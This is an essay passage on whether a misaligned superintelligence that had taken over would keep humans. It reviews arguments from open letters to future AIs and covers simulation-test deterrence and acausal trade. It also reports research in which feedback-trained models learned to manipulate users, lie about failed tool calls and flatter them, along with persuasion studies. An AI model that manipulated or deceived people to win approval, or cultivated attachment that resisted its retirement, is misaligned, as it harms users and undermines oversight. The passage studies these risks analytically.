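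Wild horses mostly fared worse than domestic ones. The wild ancestors of domestic horses are extinct. Przewalski's horse, a close relative, disappeared from the wild in Mongolia around 1969. It survived only because zoos had kept a small population descended from about a dozen captured animals. Conservationists have since returned some of that population's descendants to the steppe. People had no practical need for Przewalski's horse, so its rescue is evidence that care alone can sometimes be enough to save a species.

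### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Cattle, dogs and horses are a biased sample of the species humans have encountered, because people picked them for their usefulness. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large, mainly plant-eating wild mammals, of which people had domesticated only 14. For most of the others, contact with humans brought only hunting and the loss of their land, so we can't assume that a stronger species will find a use for a weaker one.

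People have options that animals lacked. They can talk to AIs, make agreements with them and organise against them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in 2015 that people, unlike horses, can also vote and own capital. Capital could give people an income even if machines replaced their labour. But these rights help only while somebody enforces them, and a misaligned AI that had taken over would have no need to. People therefore have much more bargaining power before a takeover than they would have afterwards.

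Resistance doesn't guarantee safety either. Aurochs were fierce, and Kitchen cites Julius Caesar's report that young Germans won praise for killing them and displaying the horns. By attacking sheep, wolves gave farmers a reason to exterminate them. Fighting back protects a weaker party if it makes an attack too difficult or dangerous, but otherwise it just makes that party more trouble to keep.

The most hopeful difference is that in this case the weaker party is building the stronger one. Wolves and aurochs had no influence over what humans would value, but developers can try to make an AI care about people, test whether they have succeeded, and refuse to build it if they have not. They may fail, and competition may push them to go ahead anyway.

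Other differences make the human position worse. People need roughly the same air, water and temperatures as the animals around them, so even careless people have had some reason to keep the planet habitable for wolves. Machines can run without breathable air or edible plants. People have also had few ways to replace cows, and are only now learning to grow meat without them, whereas a superintelligence might quickly design substitutes for anything people do.

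The table sets out what happened to each animal.

| Animal | Main uses | Substitute | Fate of the wild form | Fate of the kept form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurochs (cattle) | Meat, milk, hides, pulling ploughs | Tractors for ploughing; only partial substitutes for meat and milk | Extinct since 1627 | About 1.5 billion in 2021; people slaughter around 900,000 a day |
| Wolf (dog) | Hunting, guarding, herding, company | Machines for a few jobs, such as turning spits | Alive; lost from many regions, returning to some | Several hundred million, most of them not pets |
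| Wild horse (domestic horse) | Transport, farm work, war | Cars, lorries and tractors | Ancestor extinct; zoos saved Przewalski's horse, a close relative | In the US, including mules, about 26 million in the 1910s and 3 million in 1960; numbers have partly recovered through leisure use |

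## From 2000: the reasons an AI might have to keep humans

Cattle, dogs and horses multiplied because people had a use for them. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Other writers have since tried to work out what an AI might need people for.

In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was compiling a survey of responses to AI risk, asked online for published claims that AI is no great danger because it will always need something that humans have. He had found two. One was Butler's claim that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The other was the philosopher J. R. Lucas's 1961 argument that people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a machine can never prove. Most logicians reject Lucas's argument, and even if it were sound, few AIs would care much about those statements. One reader imagined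 "truth farms", where people would spend their lives judging such statements until the machines found a way to do it without them.

Sotala already had plenty of sources for the claim that AIs would gain by trading with people, so he set it aside and looked for arguments that killing everyone would destroy something irreplaceable. That is harder to show than a gain from trade, which only requires people to offer a good enough deal. The finished survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), discusses trade but has no section on AIs needing humans. It points out that an AI might eliminate people and replace them with a better trading partner.

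Several people have since put the case for keeping humans directly to the AIs, in open letters that they hope future systems will read in training. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, offers about forty arguments. Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023), in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, offer a shorter list, which Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, updated. This is less of a joke than it may sound. James Miller, an economist at Smith College and the first author of the 2023 letter, thinks humanity's best chance is that even an unaligned superintelligence might see a practical benefit in preserving it, as he explains in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*

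### People as a source of information

Developers trained today's language models largely on human writing, and the 2023 letter proposes that people keep producing training data if the AI lets them live at least as well as they do now. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation* adds that people might notice blind spots in a superintelligence's thinking.

*AI Needs Us?*, a forum post, makes a more ambitious argument based on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can produce a million zeros, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be described much more briefly than by listing them. The post suggests that a human life is like the coin tosses, with no description much shorter than itself. It also appeals to chaos theory. Predicting the ninth collision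 on a billiard table would require allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th would require accounting for every elementary particle in the universe. On this argument, an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible could not rely on a model of humanity, so it would keep actual humans.

However, data can be hard to compress without being worth having. A record of coin tosses is harder to compress than people are, yet nobody values it. A commenter similarly argued that an AI devoted to learning would have just as good a reason to turn people into computers that calculate pi, since the only way to learn more of its digits is to keep computing them. The post's author replied that such an AI would prefer more complex subjects. But another commenter argued that an AI could deliberately create far more interesting things than those that happen to exist.

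Unpredictability also counts against people. An AI needs to predict what humans will do mainly because humans are around to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address blind spots in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the companion to their book. They accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would benefit from varied advice, but reply that it could design a range of AI minds that are far more varied than humans and take fewer resources to run. They add that in chess, a human working with an AI beats a human alone but loses to the AI alone.

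If an AI wanted to observe human society, it would need a working one, perhaps with millions of people living much as they do now. That would be one of the better outcomes for humans. But the AI would learn less from the second million people than from the first, and if it were thorough, it might want to see how people behave in famines and wars. An AI that cared only about human history could record it and would not need anyone alive.

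### Simple explanations, truth and curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, has a theory that ties curiosity to compression. Under this theory, a learning system gets a reward each time it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed. If its best description of some data shrinks from 1,000 bits to 800, the reward is 200. It gets no reward for random noise, which has no pattern to find, or for anything it already understands.

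According to If Anyone Builds It's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a preference for simplicity would end up loving humans because they are good at simplifying things. Scientists do find short explanations for complicated observations. But an AI that wanted explanations could build machines that found them faster. If it was curious in Schmidhuber's sense, its reward would come from making progress in finding patterns, so it would also lose interest in people once it had found the patterns in them.

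Elon Musk made a similar claim in 2023 for xAI, the AI company he founded that year. He said an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans, because they are an interesting part of it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the company's plan as building an AI that cares as much as possible about truth and curiosity, on the grounds that humans generate truths and inspire curiosity. They reply that most truths have nothing to do with people. An AI could produce endless true statements of arithmetic, and if it preferred the kind of truths people tell each other, it could find a way to generate them that takes fewer resources than feeding people.

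Being interesting to an AI would not give people much protection. People find chimpanzees fascinating, yet chimpanzees are endangered. Biologists have learned a great deal from fruit flies and kill them in enormous numbers. An AI that was merely curious about people would keep as many as its research required, in whatever conditions suited the research. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* suggests that an AI that valued people as relics of its own history might preserve their brains or store a digital record of how their atoms used to be arranged.

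A curious AI could be good for people if it also cared about them. Musk may be hoping for that, but then the benefit would come from the AI's care rather than its curiosity.

### People as a backup

An AI that could run its own power stations and factories might still have a reason to keep humans, in case a disaster wrecked those facilities. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told an interviewer that keeping people would be a kind of backup, because it is in their nature to build machines and they would do so again if all the machines disappeared.

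An essayist who writes as "A. Nobody" has worked out how humans might serve an AI as a backup. A severe solar flare or an electromagnetic pulse could disable electronics without harming people. A backup is most valuable when it doesn't fail at the same time as the main system, so people might be worth keeping even if they were much worse at repairs than robots.

The AI would keep as few people as it could, because each one would use resources and add to the risk of sabotage. It would control who had children. It would also try to make everyone content, since content people would be less likely to rebel and more likely to want the AI repaired. According to A. Nobody, the AI would do this mainly through upbringing and culture, because altering people's brains or genes to make them obedient might damage the ability to improvise that made them useful. After a few generations, people might not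 be able to imagine living any other way. The restriction on having children would be the most likely cause of trouble.

A. Nobody's plan makes people depend on the AI for all their essentials, so that they have a strong reason to fix it. But people who get all their food from machines will start to starve when the machines stop. To be a good backup, they would need their own farms, tools and knowledge, which would also make them harder to control. It would take a large population, since a few hundred caretakers could replace a fuse but could hardly rebuild a chip industry.

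Vinge's version has another problem. If people had to start again from nothing, they might build an AI with different goals, so an AI that wanted paperclips couldn't rely on them as a backup for its own goals.

A. Nobody concedes that an AI would not really need human caretakers and could almost certainly design something better. It could bury spare robots deep underground, or keep copies of itself on other planets, where no single solar flare or war on Earth would destroy them all. People might be useful as an extra precaution until it had these backups.

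### What people could reveal about aliens

An AI that planned to spread through space might want to know what it would meet there. It would probably expect other AIs, and their goals would depend partly on who built them. Humans are the only known species that has evolved the ability to build an AI, so they would be the spreading AI's only direct evidence about what such builders are like.

Turchin suggests that an AI would run many simulations of the human past to find out how often civilisations like ours produce AIs and what kinds they produce. The simulations could also help resolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large universe. Turchin argues that an AI that killed everyone early on would find it harder to make these simulations accurate.

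This is a better reason than general curiosity because the AI could not replace humans with minds it had designed, which would tell it very little about what evolution tends to produce. But it is mainly a reason to collect data. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* who found the idea plausible said that the AI would need some real humans to calibrate its simulations, but only until it succeeded. Afterwards it might keep a small group to check its results, or a whole planet of people who did not know they were being watched.

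If a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious, people could also survive in huge numbers as simulations. They might not be glad of it, because an AI studying how civilisations go wrong would have to simulate the disasters too, perhaps thousands of times.

Miller, Häggström and colleagues suggest that people could serve as ambassadors to biological aliens, who might be more willing to trust an AI that had treated its makers well. A few healthy people might be enough, although the letter warns that the aliens might be able to tell survivors from recently made copies.

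### The chance that it is all a test

An AI that seems to have the world at its mercy might be in a simulation that someone is running to see what it does. In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed using this doubt to deter a hostile AI. He promised that if humanity ever built a friendly superintelligence, he would get it to simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans. A real hostile AI would then be unable to tell whether it was simulated.

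Suppose the AI assigns a probability *p* to being in a test of this kind, and expects to lose everything if it fails. Keeping people would take a share *c* of its resources. Its expected share of those resources is 1 − *p* if it kills everyone and 1 − *c* if it spares them, so it should spare them whenever *p* is greater than *c*.

Turchin gives a probability of 0.5 that an AI is in a simulation, 0.1 that the simulation is testing its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test is mainly of whether it harms its creators. Multiplying these gives 0.005. He estimates that treating people well would take at most a millionth of the AI's resources, a fraction 5,000 times smaller. The probabilities are guesses, but their product could be a thousand times too high and the AI would still have reason to treat people well.

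Donald Hobson, commenting on a draft, found a more serious problem. An AI might care only about what happens in the real world, so simulated paperclips would be worth nothing to it whether or not it passed the test. Its choice would matter only if it was in the real world, where killing everyone would free the resources needed to keep them. It would therefore do best to act as if the world were real, however high *p* was.

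Turchin has a good answer for one kind of test, in which developers run a copy of an AI in a simulation and release the original only if the copy behaves well. The copy's choices then affect how many real paperclips there will be, so even an AI that cares only about reality has a reason to behave. This reason gets weaker as the AI grows, because an AI that had spent centuries building across the galaxy would have to believe that its developers had faked all of it. Turchin replies that a simulation could mislead an AI about its age and size.

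The weakness of Nelson's promise is that a hostile AI might not believe anyone would ever build the friendly one. If people had just lost control of their most powerful AI, that would be some evidence that friendly ones were hard to build.

It is also unclear what the examiners would want, and they might reward an AI for escaping. Turchin argues that the uncertainty still favours people, because an AI that spares them can change its mind later but can't undo killing them. This is true, but it only gives an AI a reason to wait.

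If the argument worked, it would protect more people than any of the earlier ones. An examiner interested in how an AI treats humans might not be satisfied with a captive breeding population, so a cautious AI would try to look after everyone and leave them free, but only while it thought someone might be watching.

### Payment from elsewhere

Turchin suggests that an AI could keep some humans, or information about them, to sell to alien AIs or to a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar trade as the most plausible way they see for humanity to live on after a misaligned superintelligence. The AI would keep records of people, meet distant aliens, and sell them a copy, which the aliens might use to run digital humans for their own purposes. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this a happy ending, and everyone alive today would have died long before the sale.

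A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties that cannot communicate help each other. An AI here might want something done in a distant part of the universe, and an AI there might want humans to be treated well. Each may be clever enough to work out how the other thinks. If each helps only because it predicts that the other will help on the same terms, both get what they want.

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposed using this in case nobody worked out how to give an AI good values. Developers would add a simple desire to whatever other goals the AI had. For example, it might want a particular one-megabyte file, which Bostrom calls a cookie, to exist in every region of the universe the size of the one we can observe. The AI could not put the files there itself. Alien AIs could do so using very few of their resources, and some of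 them might want the AI to be kind to the people who had built it.

Bostrom combines the two desires in a formula, which apart from a tiny extra term is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂).

U₁ measures how well the AI does at its main goal, say making paperclips, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make the file, and γ sets how much the AI cares about the files. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, which it could fill with paperclips. Persuading 1% of the alien AIs to make the file would raise U by about 0.1%, so it would be worth up to 100 million galaxies to the AI. (Bostrom gives a figure of a billion, which seems to be a slip.) He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains from this trade, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1% of the weight in their decisions. By his figures, this would still leave a thousand galaxies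 for humans. With the corrected figure it would leave a hundred, which would be plenty.

However, developers would have to build in the reason Bostrom describes. He accepts that an ordinary paperclip maximiser might not trade like this, because it might value only the paperclips it had made itself or ignore far-fetched possibilities. The file would also have to be something any superintelligence could guess but a civilisation at our level could not.

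Miller, Häggström and colleagues suggest that an AI might also spare humans as part of a trade with people in other branches of the universe. If physics allows many branches, people in some of them may have built AIs that obey them. Those people could find out what a paperclip maximiser in another branch wants and make some paperclips for it, on condition that it would spare the humans in its own branch.

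Turchin thinks people could even strike such a deal with their own AI, which would treat them well in return for having been created. He compares this to the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if they are going to pay on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker no longer has a selfish reason to pay, so only someone who would pay anyway gets the lift.

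The comparison fails because the driver in the puzzle can tell whether the hitchhiker will pay, while AI developers cannot yet read an AI's intentions that well. If the developers would have built the AI whether or not it was going to be grateful, the AI gains nothing by being grateful.

How people would fare under any of these deals depends on the buyer. Some buyers might want the people now alive to flourish, and others might want only a specimen.

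### The symmetry example

Yudkowsky and Soares have a general reply to arguments that an AI would find people useful. They ask readers to imagine an AI that loves symmetry. People would give it some of what it wants, since their left and right sides match and they make very symmetrical things such as car wheels. But the AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something far more symmetrical, or replace human industry with factories that made symmetrical objects more efficiently.

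Suppose the AI valued symmetry, by an odd standard on which humans scored very highly. The people now alive would still not be the most symmetrical possible, so the AI could clone the best of them or breed better ones. Like a farmer who keeps hens in cages, it would have no reason to let them roam freely, and it would keep looking for a substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would have to care about people at least a little to keep them alive and well. They think the same is true of an AI that loved truth or beauty, and that people miss this only because those words sound nicer than "symmetry".

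Humans did not evolve to produce explanations or repair power stations for a machine. A superintelligence could choose from everything it was able to build, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the best choice were people as they are today, and a second coincidence if they worked best when free. This is a very strong argument against relying on anything people can do as an AI's reason to keep them.

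The argument that an AI would replace humans with something more efficient is weaker when the AI wants people because of what someone else thinks of them. If examiners or aliens want to see the original humans treated well, a more efficient substitute would not satisfy them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that some farmed chickens live better because people who care about chickens have put pressure on the farms. So the AI itself may not have to care about people, as long as someone who does has something to offer it. It is unclear whether any such person or alien exists.

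### Killing everyone is hard to undo

The symmetry example concerns an AI that already knows the best way to get what it wants. Before it knows that, an AI might keep people in case they turn out to be useful. This is the first argument in the letter by Miller, Häggström and colleagues. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, possibly including a reason to want people.

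Suppose that keeping a few thousand people uses a billionth of an AI's resources. The AI thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that it will later want people enough to give a thousandth of its resources to have them back. The expected benefit of keeping them is then one ten-millionth of its resources, a hundred times what keeping them uses, even if the AI has no particular use for them in mind.

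Someone replied to the letter in the character of a hostile AI and accepted most of this. The AI said it would probably keep people in some form until it knew they were no help, since keeping them would take few resources. But it warned, "Don't expect my current uncertainty to save you for long", because it would eventually work out the best strategy.

The AI could also keep its options open without keeping anyone alive. It could store human DNA, detailed brain scans and everything people have ever written. If this archive gave it 99% of the benefit, living people would add only the remaining 1%, which in the example above would just about cover their upkeep. Turchin, whose letter asks the AI to avoid irreversible changes, also suggests that an AI in need of the Earth's atoms could upload human minds first and recreate the planet later. The 2023 letter likewise asks an AI determined to kill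 everyone to make sure first that it can bring them back. Neither proposal would reassure someone who doubts that a copy made from a scan would be the same person.

An archive is an alternative to keeping people alive only once the AI can make a good one, and a newly powerful AI might not be able to scan billions of brains. In that period, killing people would destroy information that it could never recover. Unfortunately, people would also be most dangerous to it then, because they might still be able to switch it off or build a rival. By the time people were harmless and took few resources to keep, the AI would know much more about whether it wanted them.

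Turchin replies that an AI weak enough for people to threaten would still need them to run its power stations. He thinks any period when it no longer needed people but they could still threaten it would be very short, and might never happen. That may be too optimistic, because an AI with enough robots to keep its computers running could still be vulnerable to a missile.

Turchin also hopes that forty weak arguments will add up to a strong one. They would if they were independent, but many of them depend on the AI taking unlikely ideas about the universe seriously. An AI that dismissed simulations as far-fetched would probably also dismiss acausal trade and Turchin's suggestion that the universe might need a conscious observer to keep existing. When Turchin posted a summary of an earlier version in 2017, a reader pointed out that people would argue against their own extermination even if it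 would benefit the AI, so their arguments were weak evidence. Turchin answered that this doesn't apply to offers, because if someone promises an AI ten paperclips for sparing their life, their wish to live makes the promise easier to believe.

Some readers of the 2023 letter worried about what would happen if it succeeded. One feared that it might replace the risk of extinction with a risk of suffering, because few of its arguments gave the AI a reason to make human lives worth living. For example, an AI that kept a few thousand humans for their option value, in case they became useful later, would only need to keep them alive and able to breed, and it could do that in a very small space.

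## From 2020: how AI systems change what people want and do

An AI that kept people for any of these reasons would have an easier time if they were content and cooperative. It could start changing them before it took over, because systems in everyday use already affect what people want, believe and do. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues pointed out that a learning system can sometimes get better results by changing the people it serves than by serving them better.

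Such a change counts as steering only if it serves one of the AI's own goals. A chatbot that happens to make its users lonelier influences them but doesn't steer them, and one that praises a politician on a campaign's instructions is serving the campaign's goals.

### Why changing people can raise an AI's score

Recommender systems learn from clicks and viewing time, and developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. A system can do better on these measures either by giving people more of what they want or by changing them so that they want something it can supply more easily.

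Suppose a video app makes one recommendation a day for two days, and a user, Ana, rates each video out of ten. She gives cooking videos a 6. She gives angry political videos a 4, but watching one makes her angrier, so she gives the next one a 9. Two cooking videos earn 12 points and two angry ones earn 13, though the angry ones would have earned only 8 if her tastes hadn't changed. A system that maximises the total will show her the angry videos, even if nobody meant it to change Ana and it has no concept of her tastes.

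Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when this kind of influence pays. Standard training methods assume that a person scores actions by one fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues let the rule depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI's actions can change. Leaving out the state of the outside world, a system that collects approval as it goes along maximises

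R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

Here each action is scored according to the person's preferences at that moment. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who gives +100 to each one after that. Over one step, the system loses by influencing him. It breaks even over two steps and comes out ahead over three or more.

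They also proved a more general result for simple cases in which the change is permanent. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Stopping the system from planning ahead would protect Bob, but it would not prevent clickbait, which gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust only later.

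Judging everything by the person's original tastes does not always solve the problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his tastes, it would keep him believing in them, and would try to restore those beliefs if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. The most careful allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer it to the AI doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves the AI doing nothing.

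These results describe the best strategy for a given score, which training doesn't always find. Carroll and colleagues also remain cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could help people whose tastes are changing, because people manage to help friends in that position without a theory of how to do it.

### What models learn from approval

By 2024 there was some experimental evidence that language models could find these strategies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small Meta model that had been through safety training. A second model played the users and gave thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the first model to produce more of the kind of response that got a thumbs up.

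The simulated users of a therapy chatbot approved when it supported urges such as taking drugs, and within a few rounds it was encouraging those urges. A booking assistant learned to hide that its booking tool had failed. Sometimes it lied and said the booking had gone through, and sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The model also learned which users to manipulate. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, it gave it to them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language then found nothing unusual. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings, but it led the booking assistant to lie less and talk more users out of their trips.

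When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning can be an inaccurate account of what produced an answer, so it is unclear whether the model had acquired the goal of winning approval or only habits that earned it. There was no sign that the model had plans for the users beyond getting their next rating.

These users were simulated, and some were set up to approve of terrible advice, but a milder version of the same result occurred with real users in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering people and endorsing their doubts and impulses. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and that this may have weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

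Developers have kept working on this kind of training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Han and colleagues that learned to predict positive reactions from real users. The system improved results in live use but also created pressure to game the score. The 2026 method predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different lengths of time, which makes gaming easier to spot.

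*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models became misaligned when they learned to compete for simulated audiences. It suggests that real people might do better than simulated ones, because they can draw on outside knowledge and punish a model for making things up. Experiments on persuasion give some reason to doubt this.

### How far a conversation can move people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Models simply told to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points more than in a control group. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points.

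In one condition the researchers deliberately created Ana's situation. They trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would change the listener's mind, and had the chatbot send the reply with the highest predicted effect out of at least twelve. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9. By comparison, using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

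The small effect of tailoring is mildly reassuring. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system that knows a user well gradually leads the user to adopt the system's objectives as their own wishes. But that would happen over months of contact, and the experiment tested only a single sitting.

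*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
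|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human typing speed, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no bearing on whether listeners felt lied to.

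AI can also change what people do. In the same experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested 14,779 British adults. They found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another.

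The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. The AI mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause, though it mostly changed the opinions of people who did not. An AI that wanted people's labour might therefore do best to start with people who already agreed with it, and it might not have to change anyone's beliefs.

The effects of one conversation mostly wear off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the change remained after a month. When the 2026 researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. Warnings also seem to help protect people from AI political persuasion, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political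 persuasion* (2026). However, participants were paid to have these conversations, and many people now talk to a chatbot every day, so neither the initial effect nor its fading is a very good guide to what regular use does.

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the goal and told the AI to pursue it. The experiments show what a misaligned AI with the abilities of one of these models could do, but not whether any model would do it unprompted. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model manipulates and whether the manipulation works, in tests on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

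### What happens in ordinary use

The best evidence on unprompted influence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

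A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%, including conversations where the risk was only moderate. Another 0.018% showed signs that people had acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. The true rates of harm are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so.

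In the worst cases, Claude told people they were right to believe that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets. Some users addressed it as "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. Minsky thought people would be lucky if computers kept them as pets, and a few users seem to have chosen a similar role.

Claude rarely invented the false belief. Users usually proposed it and asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. This pattern shows no sign of an AI leading people towards something it wanted. A model that agreed with everyone would have moved people in different directions, depending on what they already believed.

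Worryingly, users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues then tested the kind of model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering reply, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and checked which ones received the highest scores. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. So this scoring model did not push Claude towards such answers, as training directly on users' approval might have, but it would not have trained Claude out of them either.

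### Attachment to AI

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, many describing GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and the company temporarily brought it back for paying customers. It withdrew access for developers in February 2026, and users campaigned again. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed an emotional bond with the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. Roughly two thirds expressed neither, and some users simply resented losing the choice.

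Users fought to prevent GPT-4o's replacement, an outcome that an AI with a goal of its own would also have a reason to avoid. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to win their support. OpenAI had trained it to be pleasant to talk to, and users became loyal to it as a result.

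Selection may favour models that people become attached to, even if no model plans for this. If companies keep the models that people would miss most, later models will tend to have whatever makes people miss them.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but the survey doesn't show whether AI made them lonely or lonely people turned to AI. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

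An experiment can separate the two explanations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely and spent more time with other people. The effect on loneliness was small and the evidence for it only moderate (p = 0.03), but a difference remained two weeks after the group resumed using AI.

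Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Without it, they asked other people for help. So an assistant can weaken ties between people just by being useful, even if nobody intends it to. Isolated people would also be easier for a misaligned AI to steer, since they would have fewer friends to tell them that the AI was wrong.

### Could AI change human evolution?

A stronger party can also change a weaker one by affecting who has children. Breeders predict the change with the equation R = h²S, where R is the change in a trait's average in the next generation, h² is the share of the trait's variation that comes from heritable genetic differences, and S is how far the average parent differs from the population average. If AI matchmaking favoured agreeable people, so that the average parent was 0.1 standard deviations more agreeable than the population average,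 and h² was 0.3, each generation would shift by 0.03 standard deviations. After ten generations the total shift would be 0.3 standard deviations, which few people would notice.

Deliberate breeding could work much faster, as it did with Belyaev's foxes, but it would require control over human reproduction. Undirected selection might make people harder to steer. If the people most attached to AI companions have fewer children, any inherited traits that drew them to AI would become rarer.

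The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient merger of two microbes that led to complex cells. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, Rainey and Hochberg cite AI's influence on everyday choices, including how people find partners, as evidence of growing interdependence.

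The merger of the microbes went well for both in terms of survival. One became the mitochondria, which supply energy in nearly all animal and plant cells today. But mitochondria can't live on their own, and in humans they keep only 37 genes from an ancestor that probably had thousands. The German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft quotes a similar point about the proposal, that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy". People who became part of such a unit might be very secure as a species but have little control over anything.

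This is still a long way off. Selection could act on human-AI units only if they varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation, as the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains. Children don't inherit their parents' chatbots, which come from a handful of companies and change every few months. Selection could more plausibly act on whole societies. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, takes the proposal to mean that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of culture and AI. A society that relied more on AI might then outcompete its neighbours even if its members were worse off.

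### The view that people are domesticating AI

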